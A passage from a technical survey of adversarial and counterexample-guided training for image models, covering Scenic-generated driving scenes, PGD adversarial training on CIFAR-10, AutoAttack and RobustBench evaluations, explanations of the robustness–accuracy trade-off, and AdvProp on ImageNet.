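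All nine scores are above the original scene's 33.3, but that means little because the scene was chosen for its failure. Comparing the versions with each other is more useful. Precision was only 50.5 when the background changed, so the background wasn't the main cause. It rose to 80.3 when the car's model and colour changed, which made those the first likely causes to investigate.

The later versions suggested that closeness and viewing angle mattered. With the angle fixed, precision was 58.9 when the car could be anywhere and 52.4 when it had to stay close. For a car that could be anywhere, letting the angle vary raised precision from 58.9 to 67.5. The car's model seemed to matter less for close cars, where varying it raised precision only from 53.1 to 58.6. Fremont and colleagues concluded that model, closeness and angle all contributed to the failure.

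With 150 pictures per version, differences of 5 or 6 points could be partly due to chance. There is stronger evidence that closeness matters, because with the angle free, precision was 67.5 for cars anywhere and 53.1 for close ones. Among close cars, however, fixing the angle made almost no difference (52.4 against 53.1). The effect of colour remains unclear because no version varied it alone.

### Retraining on close cars

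Fremont and colleagues next replaced 400 of the one-car training pictures, a tenth of the whole set, in three ways. The first used cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed picture. The second used pictures generated by a program for a single car close to the camera, of any model and at any angle. The third used a narrower program that also required a shallow viewing angle. They tested each resulting network on 400 ordinary pictures.

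| Replacement pictures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9 | 92.7 |
| Altered copies of the failed picture | 78.7 | 92.1 |
| Close car | 87.4 | 91.6 |
| Close car at a shallow angle | 84.0 | 92.1 |

Training on pictures from the broad program raised precision by 4.5 points and lowered recall by 1.1. For every 1,000 cars, that is roughly 60 fewer wrong boxes and 11 more missed cars. Unlike Dreossi and colleagues' experiment, this one has the right control, because the network in the first row was trained with 400 ordinary one-car pictures in place of the 400 close ones. Neither the number of pictures nor the use of new scenes can therefore explain the difference. The gain appeared on ordinary test pictures, not just on more failures.

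The paper gives only one score per training set, with no spreads. In the occlusion experiments, the spreads in precision ranged from 0.5 to 6.1 points, so a gain of 4.5 is encouraging but not conclusive, and the narrow program's gain of 1.1 may not be a real improvement. The paper also gives no separate score for close cars, so readers can't tell whether the original fault was fixed. The altered copies are a weak baseline for ordinary augmentation because they replace 400 different pictures with 400 versions of one. Augmenting the whole training set would have been a fairer test.

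Still, the copies show why it helps to generalise a failure before training on it. They all had the same car and nearly the same background, so squeezeDet could fit those details without learning anything about close cars in general. The close-car program kept the car close to the camera and varied everything else. It probably also filled a gap in the training set, since a program that spreads cars evenly over the visible road puts few right in front of the camera.

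*Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the language, describes a scale of programs that runs from one exact scene, through the same scene with random noise, to a structured type such as a badly parked car, and finally to any car on a road. A program near the specific end risks overfitting, while one near the general end produces few hard scenes. An engineer can decide how far to generalise by varying the properties one or two at a time. In this case the tests gave little reason to restrict the angle of close cars, and the program that restricted it helped less.

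### Targeted scenes against broad variety

Fremont and colleagues needed several rounds of programs to choose what to vary. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) automates this choice by measuring how much a network's loss changes with each property across a balanced set of pictures. Sarkar tested the method on a classifier of simple shapes, trained on pictures with two deliberate faults: the horizontal position revealed the shape, and the pictures covered only a few of 40 orientations. The analysis found both faults, and 3,000 pictures targeting them raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%.

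But 3,000 pictures drawn at random from the full range did better, at 82.4%, and a similar method, domain randomisation, reached 85.1%. Sarkar treats these as ideal reference points because they use balanced data, though anyone who controls the renderer can produce such data. If the original training set is badly skewed, broad variety may fix it without anyone diagnosing the failure. The close-car result is more interesting because the ordinary pictures already came from a broad program and the targeted ones still seemed to help.

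Two other studies report gains from targeted data without using Scenic. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) used generated images to find the types of scene where vehicle detectors did worst, then added real images of those types to the training data. Average precision on the generated images rose in eight of nine cases, by up to 13%. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (Guo et al., 2025) studied vehicles that share sensor data. Retraining on generated scenes reduced errors caused by occlusion and raised average precision by 3.8% to 17.8% on a transformed test set, and it also improved results on the original test set.

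### Newer tests and programs written by language models

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain et al., 2025) used Scenic with CARLA, an open driving simulator, to test models that answer questions about pictures. One test asked a small model, Qwen2-VL-7B, whether a right turn was possible in scenes where the way was clear. The model answered correctly in 83.2% of scenes at noon in clear weather but only 6.0% in heavy rain, with 200 scenes for each condition.

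The test counts only "yes" as correct. In one failure the model advised against turning because visibility was poor, so some of the drop may reflect caution rather than an inability to see the road. When asked whether the car needed to stop, the same model did better in rain (95% confidence interval 79% to 90%) than in clear weather (49% to 61%). Chaudhary and colleagues did not use the failures for retraining.

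Language models can also write the Scenic programs. *Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave several models 123 descriptions of driving scenarios, taken from crash data, UN vehicle regulations and a driving benchmark. With the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, 76.4% of the programs ran. Human evaluators rated how well the scenes from those working programs matched their descriptions, giving an average of 76.1% and an overall accuracy of 58.2%.

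Road layout scored 90.7%, but moving objects such as cars and pedestrians scored about 58%. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark that also uses a language model to write Scenic programs, likewise reports errors in complicated spatial relations and behaviours. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes.

Gao and colleagues did not measure whether such programs improve a detector. A faulty program would still produce correctly labelled pictures, but they may not show the class of scenes the engineer was targeting.

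## Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and its cost in ordinary accuracy

Dreossi and colleagues spent hours searching for their counterexamples, and Fremont and colleagues wrote programs by hand to describe theirs. An attack on the pixels of a photograph is much faster, because the network's gradient shows which way to change each pixel. A training program can therefore make new counterexamples for every batch of images. Researchers have studied this kind of training most closely on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten categories, each 32 by 32 pixels. The test set contains 10,000 of these photographs.

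### Following the gradient to a counterexample

An attack uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the change in the loss if each pixel became slightly brighter. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes this gradient only once:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*, *y*))

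Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, θ the network's weights, *L* the loss and ε the perturbation budget. The sign is +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. Suppose three pixel values are 100, 150 and 200 on a 0–255 scale, and their gradients are 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01. With a budget of 8, the new values are 108, 142 and 208, and the loss rises by about 8 × (0.02 + 0.05 + 0.01) = 0.64.

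A change of 8 levels is hard to notice, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, three per pixel. If the gradient for each value had a size of 0.001, FGSM would raise the loss by about 8 × 3,072 × 0.001 = 24.6. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the loss by only about 0.4. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that adversarial examples exist because networks behave almost linearly, so thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large one.

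The linear approximation can fail within the budget, though. Suppose the loss depends on the change δ in a single pixel value as 1 + (6δ − δ²)/20. The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM jumps to δ = 8, where the loss is 0.2, lower than the 1 it started from. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*ₜ, *y*)))

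The step size is α, and Π moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. Despite the name, the attack steps in the direction that increases the loss. With steps of 2, PGD goes from δ = 0 to 2 and then to 4, where the slope is negative, so it returns to 2. The loss is 1.4 at both δ = 2 and δ = 4, close to the maximum of 1.45 at δ = 3.

### Training against the attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe adversarial training as a min-max problem:

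min over θ of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over δ of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

where no value in δ may exceed the budget. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. For each batch, the program runs PGD against the current weights, computes the loss on the attacked images with their original labels, and adjusts the weights to lower it. It then throws the attacked images away. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 levels and a budget of 8, which researchers write as 8/255.

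Adversarial training resembles the CEGIS loop, except that the learner keeps no list of past counterexamples. It makes new ones because an image change that caused an error with the old weights may not cause one with the updated weights. It also trains on the attacked version of every image, even if the network still classifies that version correctly, in which case it is not a counterexample.

Lowering the loss on these images might not lower the worst-case loss, since the worst image changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, guarantees that it will for a small enough step if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for a real network, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

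With ordinary training, the large network classified 95.2% of the test images correctly. With adversarial training, its accuracy was 87.3% on unmodified images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. An ordinarily trained network typically scores about 0% under a strong attack at this budget, so adversarial training greatly improves accuracy on attacked images but lowers it by about 8 points on ordinary ones.

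These attacks target the network under test, whereas Dreossi and colleagues tested retrained detectors on the original detector's failures. Mądry and colleagues also ran a test similar to the latter, in which they attacked an ordinarily trained copy of the network and showed the resulting images to the robust network. It classified 86.0% of them correctly, almost as many as without an attack. Someone who ran only this test would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved, even though attacking the robust network directly could still make it fail on more than half of the test images.

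Goodfellow and colleagues had already run a control that the car-detector experiments lacked. On the MNIST handwritten digits, an ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. Training on FGSM images reduced the error rate to 17.9%, while training on images with random changes of the same size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. The improvement therefore came from the direction of the changes, not merely from training on altered images.

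The attack used in training has to be strong enough, however. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM alone at a large budget, the network learned to handle only the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large enough. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave the same answer for every image, even though ordinary training could make them accurate. Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a comparison of ways to adapt existing networks, puts the computation for training with ten attack steps at about ten times that of ordinary training.

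### Why early defences looked stronger than they were

Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that it always reached a similar loss. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would resist any attack that uses only gradients. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own network, but not for many later defences. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identify two reasons why PGD can miss adversarial examples.

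One problem with PGD is its fixed step size. In the single-pixel example, PGD would alternate between 2 and 4 forever without reaching the maximum at 3. Croce and Hein therefore designed Auto-PGD, which checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. In the example, the halved step would take it from 2 to 3.

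The other reason is the usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct category. Suppose a network gives the correct category a score of 3 and its only rival a score of 1, so the correct category's probability is 0.88. Multiplying both scores by 100 changes no answers, but the probability is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the network appears robust. Croce and Hein found this fault in a published defence. Its gradients were zero for nearly every pixel value, and dividing its scores by a constant made PGD much more effective.

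They replaced the loss with a ratio that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores:

−(correct score − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

With scores of 3, 1 and −1, this loss is −2/4 = −0.5, and multiplying all three scores by 100 does not change it. The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Across 43 defended networks, the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Auto-PGD lowered this only to 54.00% with cross-entropy, but to 48.53% with the new loss.

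AutoAttack combines four attacks, which are Auto-PGD with each of the two losses, FAB, and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the network's answer, while Square Attack uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 changes. An image counts toward a network's robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 networks the reduction was more than 10%.

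### RobustBench and attacks adapted to a defence

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. Mądry and colleagues' method has a robust accuracy of 44.04% there, not far below the 45.8% they measured themselves. Four networks with other defences have clean accuracies between 89% and 94% but robust accuracies of 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%.

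In April 2026, the top network on RobustBench had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). In July 2026, Bunzel noted in *VanillaBench* that the newest network on the RobustBench leaderboard still dated from 2024.

Another method, MeanSparse, scored higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%. It takes the top network and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. This operation can hide useful gradients from an attack. When testers adapted Auto-PGD to use a smoother substitute for the operation when calculating gradients, the score fell to 73.10%.

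Two similar cases on RobustBench are MeanSparse applied to another network and Stable Neural ODE, which adds a block designed to keep small changes from growing. The table compares each modified network with the one it was built from.

| Modification | Original network | Modified, AutoAttack | Modified, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the top network | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse on another network | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
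| Stable Neural ODE | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

All three modifications seemed to help under AutoAttack, but under an adapted attack all three networks were less accurate than the original. The apparent improvements probably arose because AutoAttack failed to find adversarial examples. Robust accuracy measured by an attack is only an upper limit on the true value, since a better search may lower it, and only a proof can supply a lower limit. Inflated figures also remain in use, and Bunzel still ranks MeanSparse first, at 75.28%.

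### How far more data and computation could go

Bartoldson and colleagues reached the top of the leaderboard by studying how robustness depends on scale. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, made by image generators, and fitted formulas to the results. The simplest has the form

loss = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that they fitted to the data. (The exponents α and β have nothing to do with the step size above.) The first two terms shrink as the network and training set grow. *E* remains however large they become, although better synthetic images lower it.

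According to the formulas, earlier networks were too large for the amount of training data. A network with 79 million weights reached 71.59% robust accuracy using the same amount of computation as the previous record holder, which had 267 million weights and reached 70.69%. The network that set the new record used more computation and 300 million different synthetic images.

Even with unlimited synthetic images as good as real ones, Bartoldson and colleagues expect robust accuracy to level off near 90%. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the processors available when they wrote. Their record network needed a little over 10²¹, so the estimate extrapolates across nearly nine orders of magnitude. All their networks have the same basic design, and a better design or training method could have a different limit. The forecast is therefore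 better evidence that scaling up the present method is impractical than that 90% is a true ceiling.

To see what might cause such a ceiling, the researchers examined the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best network. Three members of the research team classified each image, as did GPT-4, a language model that can also classify images. The three people classified about 64% of the images correctly on average, and did about 25% better on the originals. Some attacks seem to have changed what people saw in the picture. For example, an attacked image of a horse no longer looked like a horse to them.

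Bartoldson and colleagues count an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one rater chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images are invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. The rest show no clear object. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

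The test has obvious weaknesses. It used only three people, all from the research team, and they saw the attacked images before the originals, which may have made the originals easier. The estimate that people would score 90.46% on the full attacked test set assumes they would correctly classify every image the network got right. The estimate closely matches the predicted plateau, but this may be partly a coincidence, because the attacks were designed to fool one particular network, not people.

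Still, the result shows that the original label can be wrong for an attacked image even at the standard budget, though this accounts for only about 28% of the network's failures. Raters could still recognise the object in the other 1,902 images the network got wrong. Preliminary results from the same study suggest that attacks during training also create invalid images, in which case adversarial training sometimes teaches the network wrong labels.

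### Measuring the loss of clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report the clean and robust accuracy of their own networks, but not the clean accuracy that the same networks would have reached with ordinary training. Bunzel supplied this comparison for all 186 robust networks on RobustBench, across three image datasets. Exact matches were available for only about half of them. For most of the rest, Bunzel used a proxy, a related network with a published clean accuracy under ordinary training. For example, the popular WideResNet-70-16 has no such published figure, so Bunzel compared it with the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which scores 95.34%.

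| Test images and budget | Robust networks | Mean loss of clean accuracy (points) | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 in total | 20 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

The test in the second row is easier and limits the straight-line distance between the two images instead of the change to each value. CIFAR-100 photographs are the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but are sorted into 100 categories.

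Proxies make little difference on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where Bunzel found exact matches for 41 networks and proxies for 55. They matter more on CIFAR-100, where only 10 of the 38 matches are exact, though those 10 networks may differ from the rest in other ways. The average drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 is close to the drop from 95.2% to 87.3% that Mądry and colleagues measured on a single network design.

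But the average covers networks going back to 2018, and the best recent ones lose less. The top network's clean accuracy is 93.68%, 1.7 points below the 95.34% of WideResNet-40-8. That comparison understates the loss, because the top network was trained with hundreds of millions of synthetic images and WideResNet-40-8 with only the standard 50,000 photographs. The loss is 5.8 points compared with the best ordinary network on CIFAR-10, which scores 99.5%, but that network has a different design. The fairest baseline would be the same network with ordinary training on the same synthetic images, and nobody seems to have published that figure.

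### Three explanations of the trade-off

One explanation for the loss of ordinary accuracy is that some features are useful for ordinary images but easy for an attack to change. Suppose a picture has one strong feature that indicates the right category 95% of the time and that no attack within the budget can alter. It also has 10,000 weak features, each with an average value of +0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs and random variation of about 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all 10,000 varies by only about 0.01, so it gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. An attack that shifts each weak feature by 0.06, far less than its normal variation, reverses that average and makes it wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that has to withstand the attack must rely on the strong feature, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

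In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues made a theoretical argument of this kind, which Bunzel cites as showing that the trade-off is inherent and not a result of poor training. An experiment from the same year supports the idea that such fragile features are useful. Ilyas and colleagues changed images slightly so that a network put them in a wrong category, then labelled them with that category. The labels looked wrong to people, but new networks trained on these images did much better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the small changes must have contained real information about the categories.

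This explains how a trade-off can arise, but not how large it must be on real photographs. Adversarial training can also raise clean accuracy. In Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST experiments, it cut the error on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%.

A second explanation is that learning to be robust takes more data. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) builds on a model by Schmidt and colleagues in which images of each category vary randomly around an average image. There, a single example can be enough to classify ordinary images well. The estimate of the average image is slightly wrong at every pixel, but these errors mostly cancel out on a new image. An attack can exploit all the errors at once, so robust classification needs a much more precise estimate. The extra data needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of pixel values.

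Results on RobustBench support this. In 2020, one research team trained a WideResNet-70-16 with and without extra images. The extra images raised clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. The gap in clean accuracy between this network and an ordinary one must have narrowed at least a little, because an ordinary network already scores about 95% and could gain at most about 5 points from more data. Lack of data probably isn't the whole explanation, though, since Bartoldson and colleagues predict a plateau even with unlimited images.

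A third explanation starts from a mismatch between the images people would call a cat and those a network classifies as one. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) began with random noise and followed the gradient until a network was more than 90% confident that the image showed a given category. They did this many times and estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. The estimate for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one category. If the images the network classifies as cats extend in almost every direction, any photograph of a dog is probably close to one of them.

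Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had fewer such directions, and the most robust had about 250. For a few categories in the most robust networks, the images generated from noise began to look like horses, dogs or deer. This fits the human test, in which attacks on a very robust network sometimes changed what people saw.

However, the evidence is only a correlation, and adversarial training might reduce the number of directions as a side effect. The 90% threshold may also exaggerate the trend. Salvatore and colleagues note that robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%, so the same threshold selects a much narrower set of images for a robust network. The theory also explains the vulnerability of networks better than it explains why fixing it lowers clean accuracy.

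These explanations are compatible, and each may account for part of the loss in ordinary accuracy. The evidence for a shortage of data is the most useful in practice, because adding training images has raised both ordinary and adversarial accuracy in experiments.

### Attempts to narrow the gap

Some of the loss in clean accuracy may come from attacking borderline training images as strongly as the rest. Wang, Ye and colleagues identified the training images that the network could be made to misclassify with a tenth of the normal attack budget. Using weaker attacks on these images during training raised clean accuracy and hardly affected robustness. Weakening the attacks on the other images made the network much less robust.

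Their training method, RAAT, combines this idea with a penalty that makes the network's outputs change more smoothly between attacked images. With ResNet-18, a fairly small network, it raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%, averaged over three runs. But Bunzel reports a clean accuracy of 93.02% for ResNet-18 without adversarial training, so about 9 of the original 10 points of loss remain.

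Other methods move along the trade-off more than they remove it. TRADES, a loss that Bartoldson and colleagues used for their record network, has an explicit setting for this:

loss = cross-entropy on the original image + β × difference between the outputs for the original and attacked images

A larger β favours robustness over clean accuracy. Mixed classifiers combine the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one. MixedNUTS, the best of these on RobustBench, has a clean accuracy of 95.19% and a robust accuracy of 69.71%. A single robust network of the same type as its robust half, also trained with 50 million synthetic images, has a clean accuracy of 93.25% and a robust accuracy of 70.69%. Mixing therefore seems to raise clean accuracy by about 2 points and lower robust accuracy by about 1 point, which many users would accept.

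Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) report a larger improvement in *Generalist++*. They train two copies of a network, one on ordinary images and one on attacked images, and keep a running average of the two sets of weights. Later in training, they periodically copy the average back into both networks. With ResNet-18, clean accuracy was 89.09%, compared with 84.32% for standard adversarial training, and robust accuracy was 46.07%, compared with 44.37%.

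The baseline for Generalist may be too weak, because averaging weights during training can alone improve robustness. Wang, Ye and colleagues list a network closely related to ResNet-18 that combines standard adversarial training with weight averaging, and it reaches 83.50% clean accuracy and 49.89% robust accuracy. Generalist's clean accuracy is 5.6 points higher than that network's, but its robust accuracy is 3.8 points lower.

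The results for a larger network are more convincing. With WideResNet-32-10, Generalist reached 91.03% ordinary accuracy and 52.91% accuracy under attack. In Wang, Ye and colleagues' experiments, standard adversarial training of the similar WideResNet-28-10 gave 87.49% and 50.96%. Generalist scored about 3.5 and 2 points higher, even against this stronger baseline.

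## Adversarial examples used to raise ordinary accuracy on ImageNet

The leading networks on RobustBench give up some ordinary accuracy to withstand attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) instead trained on adversarial examples to raise accuracy on ordinary photographs, regardless of whether attacks could still fool the network. They used ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs and 50,000 test photographs in 1,000 categories.

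Xie and colleagues first reproduced the usual drop in accuracy from adversarial training. They used EfficientNet networks, which range from the small B0 to the large B7. B3 scored 81.7% with ordinary training but only 78.2% when trained entirely on images attacked with PGD. They then tried training on attacked images for 175 passes and on clean images afterward. B3 recovered to 81.5%, and B7 reached 84.8%, which was 0.3 points better than with ordinary training. The large network had apparently learned something useful from the attacked images. They suspected that the later training on clean images had overwritten part of what it learned, so they looked for a way to train on both kinds at once.

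### A second set of normalisation layers

Simply mixing the two kinds of image had lowered accuracy in earlier studies. Xie and colleagues blamed batch normalisation, an operation that most image networks of the time applied after each layer. A layer computes many features of an image, and batch normalisation rescales each one:

output = γ × (*x* − μ)/σ + β

Here *x* is the feature's value for one image, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over the current batch. The scale γ and the shift β are learned weights. At test time, the network uses running averages of μ and σ from training.

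Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, but a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3 on attacked ones. A batch with equal numbers of each has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 2.4. A clean image with a value of 3 is one standard deviation above the clean mean, but normalising over the mixed batch gives it a value of 0, as if it were typical. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) measured such a difference in a real network, where attacked images produced larger means and variances than clean ones.

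The solution, AdvProp, gives the network an auxiliary set of normalisation layers for attacked images. For each batch, the training program creates the attacked images by attacking the network through the auxiliary layers. It then runs the clean images through the main layers and the attacked images through the auxiliary ones, adds the two losses and updates the weights. Both kinds of image share all the other weights. The auxiliary layers add 0.5% to the size of B7, and the finished network doesn't use them.

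The method works, but the explanation is probably partly wrong. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that Xie and Yuille measured clean and attacked images through layers with different scales and shifts. When the scales and shifts were the same, the two kinds of image gave similar means and variances. Zhang and colleagues then tested the effect of separating each pair, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8/255. Accuracy on clean images was 88.1% with a single set of layers, 89.2% with separate means and variances, 94.7% with separate scales and shifts, and 94.9% with both pairs separate. They conclude that the network is learning two tasks, accuracy and robustness, and benefits from reserving a few weights for each.

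### Gains by network size and attack strength

Xie and colleagues also tested on three harder sets of images. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths. Its score, mean corruption error, compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Lower is better, and 50 means roughly half as many errors as AlexNet. ImageNet-A contains the photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues chose because ResNet-50 failed on them. Stylized-ImageNet replaces the texture of each photograph with that of a painting while keeping the shapes. Each cell below gives the score with ordinary training, then with AdvProp.

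| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-C (lower is better) | ImageNet-A | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.3 → 77.6 | 70.7 → 66.2 | 6.7 → 7.1 | 13.1 → 14.6 |
| B3 | 81.7 → 81.9 | 62.9 → 57.8 | 17.9 → 18.0 | 17.8 → 21.4 |
| B5 | 83.7 → 84.3 | 62.3 → 56.2 | 29.4 → 34.4 | 20.8 → 24.4 |
| B7 | 84.5 → 85.2 | 59.4 → 52.9 | 37.7 → 44.7 | 21.8 → 26.6 |

B7's gain of 0.7 points on ordinary photographs is about 350 more correct answers out of 50,000. The paper doesn't report how much accuracy varied between repeated runs, but chance probably doesn't explain the larger networks' gains. B5, B6 and B7 all gained at least 0.6 points, while two networks of identical design trained on ImageNet by Yan and colleagues differed by only 0.05 points.

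The small networks' gains are less certain, because Xie and colleagues tried four attack strengths on the same test images and reported the best result for each network. B0 scored 77.6% at a strength of 1/255 but 77.1% at 4/255, slightly below its score with ordinary training. B7 did better than with ordinary training at every strength, reaching 85.3% at 6/255. A small network may lack the capacity to learn from both clean and strongly attacked images.

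The gains on the harder sets are much larger. The gain on ImageNet-A is the easiest to interpret, since the photographs are unmodified and none of these networks was used to select them. On the other two sets, the test images were 224 pixels square, far smaller than B7's usual input, so some of the improvement there could come from handling small images better.

### Training on the same mixture without separate layers

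The ablation keeps the mixture of clean and attacked images but uses a single set of normalisation layers. All attacks have a budget of 4/255, and the scores are for ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Network | Ordinary training | Mixture, one set of layers | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 73.5 | 77.1 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3 | 77.9 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 85.2 |

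Training the ResNets on attacked images lowers their accuracy without separate layers and raises it with them. But for B7, the separate layers account for only 0.1 points of the 0.7-point gain, so a large enough EfficientNet can benefit from attacked images without them. The layers help more on the harder test sets. On ImageNet-A, B7 scored 37.7% with ordinary training, 40.4% with the plain mixture and 44.7% with AdvProp.

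Xie and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found only drops in accuracy on ImageNet because they used weaker networks and attacks with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Network size can't fully explain the drops, because ResNet-200 is large and still lost accuracy with the plain mixture.

### Why robust networks still lose accuracy

The finished AdvProp network isn't robust to attack, so the method doesn't remove the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness seen on CIFAR-10. When Zhang and colleagues tested their two-task network using its clean-image layers, it classified 94.9% of ordinary images correctly but only 0.1% under AutoAttack. With its attacked-image layers, the same network scored 82.8% and 46.2%. The finished AdvProp network always uses the clean-image layers, so it has higher ordinary accuracy but less robustness.

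With separate layers, the attacks also need not be weak. Xie and Yuille trained ResNet-152 against attacks with a budget of 16/255, and it still scored 0.4 points higher through its clean-image layers than with ordinary training. A user who wanted both benefits would have to know which layers to use for each image, but *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) notes that the network has no information at test time about whether an image has been attacked.

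### Seven times the computation

AdvProp's attack takes five steps, each requiring about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Training on both the clean and the attacked images adds the equivalent of two more, so AdvProp takes about seven times as much computation as ordinary training. In *Fast AdvProp*, Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) compared several ways of allocating computation when training ResNet-50.

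| Training | Relative cost | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 76.2 |
| AdvProp, five attack steps | 7 | 77.0 |
| AdvProp, one attack step | 3 | 77.5 |
| AdvProp, five steps, a seventh of the passes | 1 | 66.8 |
| Fast AdvProp | 1 | 76.5 |

Fast AdvProp attacks only a fifth of the images, with a single step, and reuses the gradient from the attack to update the weights. It raised accuracy by 0.3 points on ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, and gave no gain on ResNet-101. With equal training compute, then, attacked images improve ordinary accuracy very little, although they still reduce errors on ImageNet-C by 2 to 3 points.

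Cutting AdvProp to 15 passes is a harsh test, since any network would do badly after so little training. Mei and colleagues didn't run the more useful comparison, which would give ordinary training seven times its usual computation. The extra computation might not help much, since Herrmann and colleagues report in a later study of vision transformers that longer ordinary training did not improve their baseline.

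The extra computation could also be used to train a larger network, such as B7 instead of B6. B6 with AdvProp scored 84.8%, compared with 84.5% for ordinary B7, and needs about half as much computation to classify each image. Training it takes roughly three and a half times as much computation as training B7 the ordinary way, but that could be worthwhile for a network that will classify billions of images.

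Ordinary augmentation also improves accuracy and takes much less compute than AdvProp. AutoAugment, a fixed set of rotations, colour changes and similar alterations, raised B7's accuracy from 84.0% to 84.5% by itself. AdvProp alone raised it to 84.9%, and the two together raised it to 85.2%. On the five smallest networks, AutoAugment did at least as well as AdvProp at the one attack strength tested.

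### Pyramid attacks for vision transformers

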